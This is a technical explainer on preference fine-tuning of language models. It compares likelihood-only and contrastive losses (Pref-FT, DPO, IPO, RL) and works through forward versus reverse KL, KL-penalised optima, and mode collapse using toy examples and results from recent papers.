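# When mode-seeking updates help: where high-reward responses sit under the reference policy

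## The claim and the concepts it rests on

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and it has usually had supervised training on good example answers too. Developers then collect comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a judgement from a person or another model about which response is better. Training on these comparisons makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that is judged better.

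A likelihood-only objective raises the probability of winning responses. A contrastive objective raises the probability of the winning response in a pair relative to the losing one, so part of each update, called the negative gradient, lowers the probability of the losing response. By 2024 both kinds were in use, and published comparisons disagreed about which methods were good enough.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for the disagreement in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They argued that what works depends largely on how likely the best responses are under the model that training starts from. If that model already produces them often, raising their likelihood can be enough. If it rarely produces them, a negative gradient helps, as does on-policy sampling, which means training on responses drawn from the current version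 of the model.

Suppose someone asks a model for a thank-you note. The model nearly always writes four warm sentences, and four warm sentences are what people like best. The reward peak, meaning the response or group of similar responses with the highest reward, is then an aligned peak. Now suppose someone asks which time zone Lisbon is in and wants only the answer, while the model has a habit of writing three paragraphs and gives a one-line reply once in a thousand tries. That is a misaligned peak. ("Aligned" here means only that the two distributions line up. It has nothing to do with AI alignment.)

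### Preference pairs, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model defines a policy $\pi(y\mid x)$, a probability for every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before preference training. A preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. In the standard recipe, set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), both responses come from the reference policy, so a response that the reference policy almost never produces will almost never appear in the data.

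To get from comparisons to a quantity worth maximising, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in rewards:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

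The training goal is then high reward with a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Tajwar and colleagues treat the penalized objective as a surrogate, since the ultimate goal is the highest true reward with no penalty. But in practice a learned reward model replaces $r^*$, and a policy that can move far from the reference will exploit the model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps responses diverse.

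The penalty also discourages moving to a misaligned peak. A policy that puts all its probability on one response has a penalty of $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. This is $2.3\beta$ for a response with reference probability one in ten and $13.8\beta$ for one in a million, so whether the move improves the objective depends on $\beta$ as well as on the reward.

### Four losses, and the term that pushes down

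Pref-FT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pref-FT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The rejected response does not appear, so there is nothing to push down. Best-of-N training has the same shape. One draws $N$ responses, keeps the one with the highest reward, and maximises its likelihood. Tajwar and colleagues also built a version with an explicit push-down term, which makes for a clean test because the two losses differ in nothing else:

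$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BoN}} = -\log\pi(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)\;+\;\underbrace{\lambda\sum_{y_j\neq y_{\text{best}}}\log\pi(y_j\mid x)}_{\text{pushes down (absent from plain best-of-N)}}.$$

They usually set $\lambda$ to 1. The added term has no lower bound because a log-probability can fall indefinitely, so they applied it only to responses whose probability was still above a threshold.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs directly:

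$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\;\underbrace{-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{pushes down}}\right)\right].$$

Each update moves along $\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, scaled by a weight that measures how wrongly the model currently ranks the pair. The weight starts at one half, when the policy and reference are identical. It shrinks, but never reaches zero, as the policy comes to favor $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the reference does.

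Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\;\underbrace{-\;\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{pushes down}}\;-\;\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right],$$

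with $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$. IPO therefore has a target for the gap, namely $1/(2\tau)$. Below the target it behaves much like DPO. If the gap overshoots, the update reverses, and the rejected response goes back up. So the label "pushes down" holds for IPO only until the margin reaches its set value.

Any loss that raises the probability of one response must lower that of others, since probabilities sum to one. A negative gradient, by contrast, directly lowers the probability of a particular response. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO also produce negative gradients, though they don't use pairs of responses. They sample from the current policy, score the samples with a reward model, and normalise the scores within the batch, so a response that scores below the batch average gets a negative weight. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) instead multiplies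 each log-likelihood by the exponential of the reward, which is always positive.

| Method | Samples from the current policy | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-FT, offline best-of-N, offline RWR | no | no |
| Online best-of-N, online RWR | yes | no |
| DPO, IPO | no | yes |
| REINFORCE, PPO | yes | yes |

### Forward KL, reverse KL and the word "mode-seeking"

Write $q$ for the target distribution and $p$ for the policy in training. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure the distance between them:

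$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The forward sum weights each response by its probability under the target, so the penalty is large when a response is likely under the target but has almost no probability under the policy. The reverse sum weights by the policy's probabilities instead, so the large penalties fall on responses that the policy produces but that are unlikely under the target. A good response that the policy almost never produces adds little to this sum.

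A target distribution with two peaks shows the difference between forward and reverse KL. Suppose the target gives 49.5% to a terse answer, 49.5% to a thorough one, and 1% to a rambling one. A policy that commits to the terse answer, with 98% there and 1% on each of the others, has a forward KL of 1.59 and a reverse KL of 0.63. A policy that spreads itself evenly over all three has a forward KL of 0.36 and a reverse KL of 0.91. Forward KL is lower for the even policy, which covers both peaks but rambles a third of the time, and is therefore called mode-covering. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it is lower for the policy that commits to one peak.

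Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual mapping, in which supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL. The book's accompanying *Lecture 10* attributes this to the source of the samples, since supervised training averages over data and reinforcement learning averages over the model's own output. The match with reverse KL is exact only when the objective includes the KL penalty. Minimising the forward KL directly would require sampling from the ideal target, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes as intractable. Supervised methods avoid this by using a dataset in place of the target.

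DPO and IPO fit this scheme less neatly than the label suggests. Tajwar and colleagues say that contrastive methods do not optimise the reverse KL. They call these methods mode-seeking because the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to the responses that are already most likely under the current policy. "Mode" here refers to a mode of the policy, whereas in the two-peaked example it refers to a mode of the target. The two coincide when the peak is aligned but differ when it is misaligned, which is the case where contrastive methods are supposed to work especially well.

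GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the familiar intuition about the two directions of KL divergence does not simply carry over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the reward, the reference policy and $\beta$ together determine the shape of the target. If the target has only one tall peak, a policy that matches it perfectly will look collapsed, whichever divergence was used to train it.

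### Peak match and data coverage

Tajwar and colleagues vary how well the reward peak matches the reference policy, which they propose to measure by any divergence between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\exp(r^*)$. They also vary how well the preference data covers the reference policy's responses, measured by the average probability density that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to the responses in the dataset. They set no threshold for either measure.

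The coverage measure is easy to misread because a low value means only that the data are far from what the model usually produces. That is bad if the data are also far from the reward peak, but good if they are on it. In the language-model experiment that tests low overlap, shorter responses earn more reward and the dataset consists mostly of very short responses, so the data are unusual for the model but close to the peak. The length experiments cover three of the four combinations of the two conditions. They do not test an aligned peak with data far from the reference policy.

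The advice to practitioners comes as three cases:

- When the reward peak lies where the reference policy is unlikely to go, on-policy sampling generally helps.
- When, in addition, the preference data are skewed away from the reference policy, an explicit negative gradient helps too.
- When the peak already lies where the reference policy is likely to go, offline supervised methods can work well, and neither on-policy sampling nor a negative gradient may be necessary.

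Elsewhere, the same paper gives a looser condition on the negative gradient. In its summary of the offline experiments, a negative gradient beats supervised methods whenever the peak is in a less likely region, with no mention of skewed data. The experiments support this broader version, since DPO also beat Pref-FT on a misaligned peak when the data overlapped well with the reference policy. The wording of the main claim also varies. The preprint's abstract credits methods that use on-policy sampling "or" a negative gradient, while the abstract of Tajwar and colleagues' 2024 ICML paper has "and". The "or" version is the stronger claim because it means that either ingredient is useful alone.

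The advantage of mode-seeking updates shrinks when high-reward responses are already likely under the reference policy, but it need not disappear. A negative gradient also reliably widens the likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses without necessarily making the preferred response more likely. Tajwar and colleagues say that this further result requires sufficiently different responses, enough model capacity, and a suitable reference policy. Otherwise, the probability taken from the rejected response goes to responses outside the pair, which may be good or bad.

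### Three things "help" can mean

One method can help more than another by producing a better final policy, by reaching a good policy sooner, or by learning more from the same limited data. Evidence for one of these advantages is often not evidence for the others.

Tajwar and colleagues hold that all these methods aim at the same optimal policy in theory, but that reaching it would take full data coverage and infinite computation. If so, the case for mode-seeking updates cannot rest on that policy. Even at the optimum, GX-Chen and colleagues point out, two responses with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one at any $\beta$. And where the model family cannot represent the target, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small $\beta$ will drive the policy towards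 collapse.

Tajwar and colleagues' theoretical argument is mainly about speed. They argue that under reverse KL, even a model able to match the target exactly will move probability onto a subset of the good responses within a few gradient steps, whereas the textbook argument for mode-seeking assumes a model too limited to match the target. The speed matters because practitioners stop training early to avoid overfitting. But the shift may not happen as quickly when the peaks are misaligned and the model produces a high-reward response only once in a million tries. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) observes that when a model trains on its own samples, sequences that are already likely dominate the updates, and unlikely ones receive very little gradient.

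A finite dataset imposes separate limits. Suppose people truly prefer one response to another 80% of the time, and the dataset records three judgements of that pair. All three will favour the better response about half the time, making the preference look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the DPO optimum in such a case gives the losing response probability zero, however strong the KL penalty. They address this with IPO's fixed margin. They also give an example with three possible responses, one of which never appears in the data. The loss then has infinitely many minima, because it doesn't determine how much probability the missing response should get. If the missing response is the reward peak, no offline loss can recover that fact from the data.

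Making every response in a preference dataset good does not necessarily help either. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open language model of the same name, describes regenerating the responses in an older preference dataset with better models, which brought no improvement over the old data. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the chosen and rejected responses had both become so good that the contrast between them no longer meant much. Pairs with a deliberately wide gap in quality did significantly better.

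## Theory: where each objective ends up

Preference training usually stops early, but a toy case can show where each loss would take the policy if training went on indefinitely. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy produces with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Each preference pair consists of two independent draws from the reference policy, and a judge picks the winner according to the Bradley-Terry model. The KL penalty has β = 0.2. Suppose first that C has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0, so the peak is misaligned.

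### Likelihood training ends at the selected responses

Tajwar and colleagues treat offline likelihood-only methods together, in a result they number Lemma 6.3. These methods draw responses from the reference policy, give each one a weight $F(x,y)\ge 0$, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[F(x,y)\,\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference policy by the weights and normalising:

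$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,F(x,y)}{Z_F(x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\pi)=Z_F(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi\big)+\text{constant}.$$

The divergence is a forward KL, which is zero only when the two distributions match, so a model flexible enough to represent $\tilde\pi$ ends up at $\tilde\pi$. The paper's main text calls the target the optimal policy, but the proof is for $\tilde\pi$, which is the optimal policy only for one choice of weights.

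In Pref-FT, the weight of a response is its chance of beating a second draw from the reference policy. The share of each response among the winners is therefore

$$P_{\text{win}}(y)=2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),$$

where the 2 appears because either member of the pair could be $y$. For C this is 0.02 × (0.99 × 0.731 + 0.01 × 0.5), or 0.0146. Training on preferred responses until convergence raises C from 1% to about 1.5%.

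A bigger reward for C would barely raise its probability. A response's chance of winning a comparison cannot exceed one, so its probability can at most double when the pairs come from the reference policy. Best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N, and raising C's probability to 0.60 with it would take N = 92.

### The penalised objective ends at a tilted reference policy

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective has a closed form:

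$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant. To see why the optimum takes this form, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. Everything collapses into a single divergence, an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

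The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising the objective means minimising a reverse KL towards $\pi^*$ (Tajwar et al., Lemma 6.1).

In the toy case, the reward multiplies C's weight by $e^{5}$, about 148. The weights become 0.90, 0.09 and 1.48, and dividing by their total gives 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60. The penalty keeps the optimum from putting all its probability on C. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.92, for a net 0.08. The mixture has a reward of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.42, for a net 0.18.

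DPO reaches the same distribution without sampling. With unlimited data, the loss on a pair is lowest when the model's predicted win rate equals the true one, and that requires

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}=r(C)-r(A)=1.$$

Rearranging shows that C is 1.65 times as likely as A, exactly as in $\pi^*$. If the data contain every pair of responses, these conditions determine the whole policy. IPO, the other contrastive loss, leads to a different policy because it tilts the reference policy by each response's overall win rate instead of its reward. With τ = 0.2, it gives C a probability of only 0.03.

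Lemma 6.1 also covers on-policy versions of weighted likelihood training, but for these the proof assumes that they minimise the same penalised loss, and some do not. If Pref-FT is repeated in rounds, each with fresh pairs from the latest policy and no KL penalty, every round multiplies the odds of C against A by between 1.46 and 1.86. The probability of C passes 0.60 in the thirteenth round and keeps rising towards 1, well past its value under $\pi^*$. A likelihood-only method can therefore reach a rare peak by resampling, provided the rare response keeps appearing in the samples.

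### Why the figures support the claim, and how far

If the reward moves from C to A, the peak is aligned, and A ends with probability 0.94 under Pref-FT and 0.999 under DPO. These probabilities are also expected rewards, because the peak has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. DPO's advantage over Pref-FT is therefore 0.585 when the peak is misaligned and 0.058 when it is aligned, a tenfold difference. The advantage is small in the aligned case because the reference policy already has an expected reward of 0.90, which leaves little room for improvement. There is much more room when the peak is misaligned, but the ceiling of 2 prevents Pref-FT from using it.

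Tajwar and colleagues describe this pattern, but it is not evidence that a negative gradient is necessary. Reward-weighted regression has no negative gradient, yet with weights $\exp(r/\beta)$ its end point is also $\pi^*$ by Lemma 6.3, with C at 0.60. The end points differ because some methods weight reward more steeply than others. In the misaligned case, Pref-FT's end point is exactly the penalised optimum for β ≈ 2.6, a very strong KL penalty. If contrastive losses beat a well-weighted likelihood loss in practice, the reason must be the path training takes or the finite data.

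Pref-FT's end point also depends on how the pairs are collected. If half of all responses in the data are C, and A and B share the rest in their old proportions, Pref-FT ends with C at 0.62. DPO still ends with C at 0.60, because its end point depends on the rewards and the reference policy, not on how often each pair occurs. Data skewed towards the peak therefore improve the end point of likelihood training. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to add a negative gradient when the data are skewed away from the reference policy, unless the negative gradient helps in some way other than improving the end point.

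### How β limits the move to a rare peak

C overtakes A in the optimum only when $0.01\,e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 0.90. More generally, a better but rarer response $y_2$ overtakes $y_1$ when

$$\beta<\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

For C and A the threshold is $1/\ln 90$, or about 0.22, so the choice of β = 0.2 was only just small enough.

| | C, when only C has reward 1 | A, when only A has reward 1 |
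|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.010 | 0.900 |
| Pref-FT | 0.015 | 0.942 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.027 | 0.961 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.985 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 0.221 | 0.996 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.996 | above 0.999 |

At β = 0.5, a perfectly trained DPO policy answers with C only about 7% of the time, and its advantage over Pref-FT is about the same for both kinds of peak (0.055 and 0.044). At β = 1 the order reverses and DPO gains more on the aligned peak, though both gains are tiny. So the end-point argument for contrastive losses on misaligned peaks holds only when β is small or, equivalently, the reward scale is large, because the formula depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$.

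Making C rarer lowers the threshold only slowly, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of C's reference probability. If that probability were one in a million and A's were still 0.90, the threshold would fall only to about 0.07. Many reinforcement learning runs use a β far below that. In those runs the optimum is concentrated on the rare peak, and the difficulty is reaching it during training.

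### Which peaks survive in the optimum

"Direction of KL" can refer either to the divergence between the policy and its target, which the two lemmas cover, or to the divergence that penalizes leaving the reference policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) connect the two in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the published version of the paper from the previous section. They argue that changing the penalty changes the target, but has less effect on which peaks survive than the reward scale, the reference probabilities and β do.

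Their main tool is the log-ratio of two responses in the optimum, in which the normalising constant cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, the higher-reward response ends up $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than $10^{43}$. A reward difference that few people would care about therefore effectively eliminates one of the two peaks.

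The formula was tested on a policy over 100 tokens, trained for 3,000 gradient steps. One peak had reward 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, and the other had reward 1.0 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the optimal policy favors the rarer peak below β ≈ 0.13, and in the simulations the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10. But the trained policy started from a uniform distribution rather than the reference policy, so it sampled the rare peak regularly from the first step. The experiment therefore confirms where the optimum is, but not whether a policy that starts at the reference would find it.

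Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one gives a different optimum, $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case with C rewarded, the probability of C at β = 0.5 is 0.51 under the forward penalty and 0.07 under the reverse. At β = 0.2 the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.60. At β = 0.1 the reverse penalty gives C the higher probability, 0.996 compared with 0.90. The direction of the penalty can therefore matter a lot, perhaps more than GX-Chen and colleagues suggest in their summary. They are right, though, that the words "covering" and "seeking" are a poor guide to the result.

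*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the reverse-KL optimum gives every response some probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true in the sense that no probability reaches exactly zero, but with β = 0.001 and C rewarded, A keeps a probability of less than one in $10^{432}$. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that giving it any probability makes the penalty infinite, so no reward can make the optimum include it.

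GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which was already the more likely answer under the starting model.

This fits the paper's general message better than it fits the formula. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between answers 1 and 2, so a run that ends with only one answer has overshot unless the starting model was already that lopsided. A run that ended on 2 went against the starting model's preference. Training dynamics probably explain part of the collapse. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that, with no KL penalty, the policy collapses to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.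 *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective, and treats the KL penalty as only a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks the most likely good response in a batch as an anchor and gives each other good response a bonus that exactly cancels its lower reference probability. If A and C both had reward 1 in the toy case, the ordinary optimum would favour A by 90 to 1 at every β. MARA would raise C's reward to 1.90, and the two would tie. But MARA can do this only if C appears in the batch, so it does not solve the problem of finding a rare peak.

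In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs produced both answers about equally often. The gains were smaller in less artificial settings. On creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B, MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, measured by a reward model not used in training. GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, scored 1.32 and 1.28. All four scores had standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct answers rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 with the reverse penalty and 4.6 with the forward one, but a diversity measure based on sentence embeddings did not improve. In a drug-design task with 10,000 reward evaluations per run, MARA found an average of 6,834 high-reward molecules, compared with 6,569 for the baseline.

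### Collapse onto one strategy

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study the same kind of concentration in models trained on problems with checkable answers. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. In their tests, these groups matched recognisable methods for solving mathematics problems fairly well.

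One theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants without a KL penalty. As long as accuracy stays between 0 and 1, and under assumptions about the learning rate and the length of solutions, nearly all the probability for a problem moves onto one strategy with high probability. Another theorem asks whether a penalty can prevent this. With a reverse KL penalty, Huang and colleagues get the same exponential formula as GX-Chen and colleagues, only over strategies instead of single responses. If the best strategy has reference probability $\nu$ and leads the runner-up by $\Delta_R$, it receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the probability whenever

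$$\frac{\Delta_R}{\beta}\ \ge\ \ln\frac{(1-\nu)(1-\epsilon)}{\nu\,\epsilon}.$$

If C is treated as a strategy with $\nu$ = 0.01 and a lead of 1, the condition guarantees it 95% of the probability once β is below 0.13. The same guarantee requires β below about 0.05 with a forward KL penalty, and below about 0.07 with a Jensen-Shannon penalty, a symmetric alternative.

The two analyses disagree about ties, which matter a good deal to GX-Chen and colleagues. Huang and colleagues argue that two strategies will rarely have exactly equal effective rewards in practice, so a small β nearly always has a gap to magnify. They also predict a worse outcome than in the 1-or-2 task, where the collapsed runs still earned nearly full reward. They argue that a model needs a minimum number of strategies to stay accurate, and that accuracy drops abruptly once training leaves it with fewer.

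Their benchmark results are consistent with the KL penalty having little effect. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% after GRPO both with and without the penalty, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% both ways. Their own method, which trains the model on each problem with four suggested approaches and penalises uneven growth among them, raised the scores to 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 13.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. The suggestions alone gave 43.3% and 10.0%. The exam has only thirty problems, with four attempts at each, so the larger gain is 16 more correct answers out of 120.

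The formula favours the strategy with the highest reward, but Huang and colleagues also describe training as amplifying whatever preference the model already has. On a misaligned peak, the model can prefer a different strategy from the one with the highest reward, so it is unclear which would win. This is a concern for the claim about mode-seeking.

### Coverage, exact rewards and convergence

The end points depend on data that cover every response, exact rewards, and training to convergence. The toy case shows roughly how much each condition matters.

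In 1,000 preference pairs, C would be compared with another response about 20 times. Even if we already knew that A and B were equally good, we could only estimate C's reward advantage as 1 give or take 0.5. DPO divides this estimate by β, so an error of one standard deviation moves C's final probability to 0.11 or 0.95. Pref-FT would put it at 0.015 give or take 0.004, which is reliably wrong. DPO's reward estimate is right on average, but its policy is extremely noisy. If C's probability under the reference policy were one in a million, C would almost certainly be missing from the data.

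Drawing more samples helps only up to a point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilted optimum without training by sampling 8,192 reference responses per prompt and reweighting them by their exponentiated rewards. A response with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled would appear in fewer than 1% of these pools.

The optimum amplifies errors in the reward just as it amplifies true differences. If a reward model scored B at 0.57 instead of 0, B would overtake C in the optimum at β = 0.2, because B starts with nine times C's reference probability. A smaller β increases the effect of C's true advantage, but it also increases the effect of overrating any other response. Pref-FT's ceiling of 2 limits both the benefit from good labels and the damage from bad ones.

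Convergence may be the hardest condition to meet. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a case where the reference policy makes a second-best response only twice as likely as the best one and divides the remaining probability among worthless responses. Although the best response is not rare, REINFORCE with a fixed reference first moves probability towards the second-best response. The policy's coverage becomes exponentially worse before training can bring the policy close to the optimum and keep it there. Expected reward rises throughout this phase, so the training curve does not show that coverage is getting worse. The lower bound on training time grows in proportion to $\exp(1/(16\varepsilon))$, where ε is the allowed shortfall from the optimum. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the bound by more than $10^{24}$.

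## Theory: what one update does to an unlikely response

Training can move probability towards a second-best response long before it reaches the best one, and a single gradient step shows why. The same three responses have current probabilities of 0.90 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.01 for C, and the target now gives 0.90 to C and 0.05 to each of the others. C is a misaligned peak, and forward and reverse KL raise its probability at very different speeds.

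### The two logit updates

Give each response its own adjustable score, called a logit and written $f_j$, and let the policy be the softmax of the logits:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{f_j}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}},\qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial f_j}=p_i\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-p_j\big).$$

Raising one logit takes probability from every other response in proportion to what that response has.

The forward KL depends on the policy only through $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$, and the derivative of this sum with respect to $f_j$ is $p_j-q_j$. For the reverse KL, differentiating $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$ gives $p_j\,[\log(p_j/q_j)-\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)]$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the logits by

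$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q_j-p_j),\qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p_j\left[\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}+\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\right].$$

This is Lemma 6.4 in Tajwar and colleagues. In the example, with $\eta=1$, the updates are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Target probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Logit change, forward KL | −0.85 | −0.04 | +0.89 |
| Logit change, reverse KL | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.07 |
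| Probability after forward step | 0.776 | 0.175 | 0.049 |
| Probability after reverse step | 0.855 | 0.132 | 0.013 |

The factor $p_j$ in front of the reverse-KL bracket causes the difference. C has by far the largest bracket, 7.1, but its current probability of 0.01 reduces that to 0.07. The factor appears because reverse KL averages over what the policy produces, and C makes up only 1% of that. If C's starting probability were one in a million, the forward step would still raise its logit by 0.90, but the reverse step would raise it by only 0.000016.

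Reverse KL also raises B, which is already above its target. Under reverse KL, a logit falls only if the response's probability is more than $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ times its target, which is 13.6 times here. A is at 18 times its target and B at only 1.8 times, so the early steps move probability from one wrong response, A, to another, B. If training continues at the same learning rate, B rises to about 0.45 before it falls, and C passes one half on the eleventh step, compared with the fourth under forward KL.

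This comparison favours likelihood training because it assumes the training data contain C as often as the target does. Pref-FT on pairs from the reference policy has a target that gives C a probability of only 1.5%, so its first step raises C's logit by only 0.0046. A reverse-KL step towards the penalised optimum from the previous section, which gives C a probability of 60%, raises it by 0.05. A mode-seeking method can therefore still be faster in practice because it has a better target, even though its divergence slows it down.

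The lemma also assumes plain gradient descent on independent logits. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, which can offset a small factor. In a language model, responses share parameters, so an update to one response also changes others.

### What Theorem 6.5 requires

Tajwar and colleagues use the two updates to argue that reverse KL moves probability more aggressively than forward KL. Their Theorem 6.5 is about how much one step changes the log-odds of one response, $x_1$, against another, $x_2$. This change is written $\Delta^f$ for forward KL and $\Delta^r$ for reverse KL.

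In Case 1 the policy gives both responses the same probability $p$, but the target favours $x_1$. The changes are $\Delta^f=\eta\,(q_1-q_2)$ and $\Delta^r=\eta\,p\,(\log q_1-\log q_2)$. By the mean value theorem, the difference in logarithms equals $(q_1-q_2)/c$ for some $c$ between $q_2$ and $q_1$, so

$$\frac{\Delta^r}{\Delta^f}=\frac{p}{c}.$$

Reverse KL moves faster than forward KL only if the current probability exceeds $c$. With targets of 0.90 and 0.05, $c$ is 0.29. The reverse step is then 1.4 times as large as the forward step if both responses now have probability 0.40, but only 1/29 as large if both have probability 0.01. The theorem includes this condition as a lower bound $\delta_1$ on $p$, but specifies $\delta_1$ only as an appropriate positive constant. Only the proof shows that $\delta_1$ lies between the two targets, so a rare peak is unlikely to reach it.

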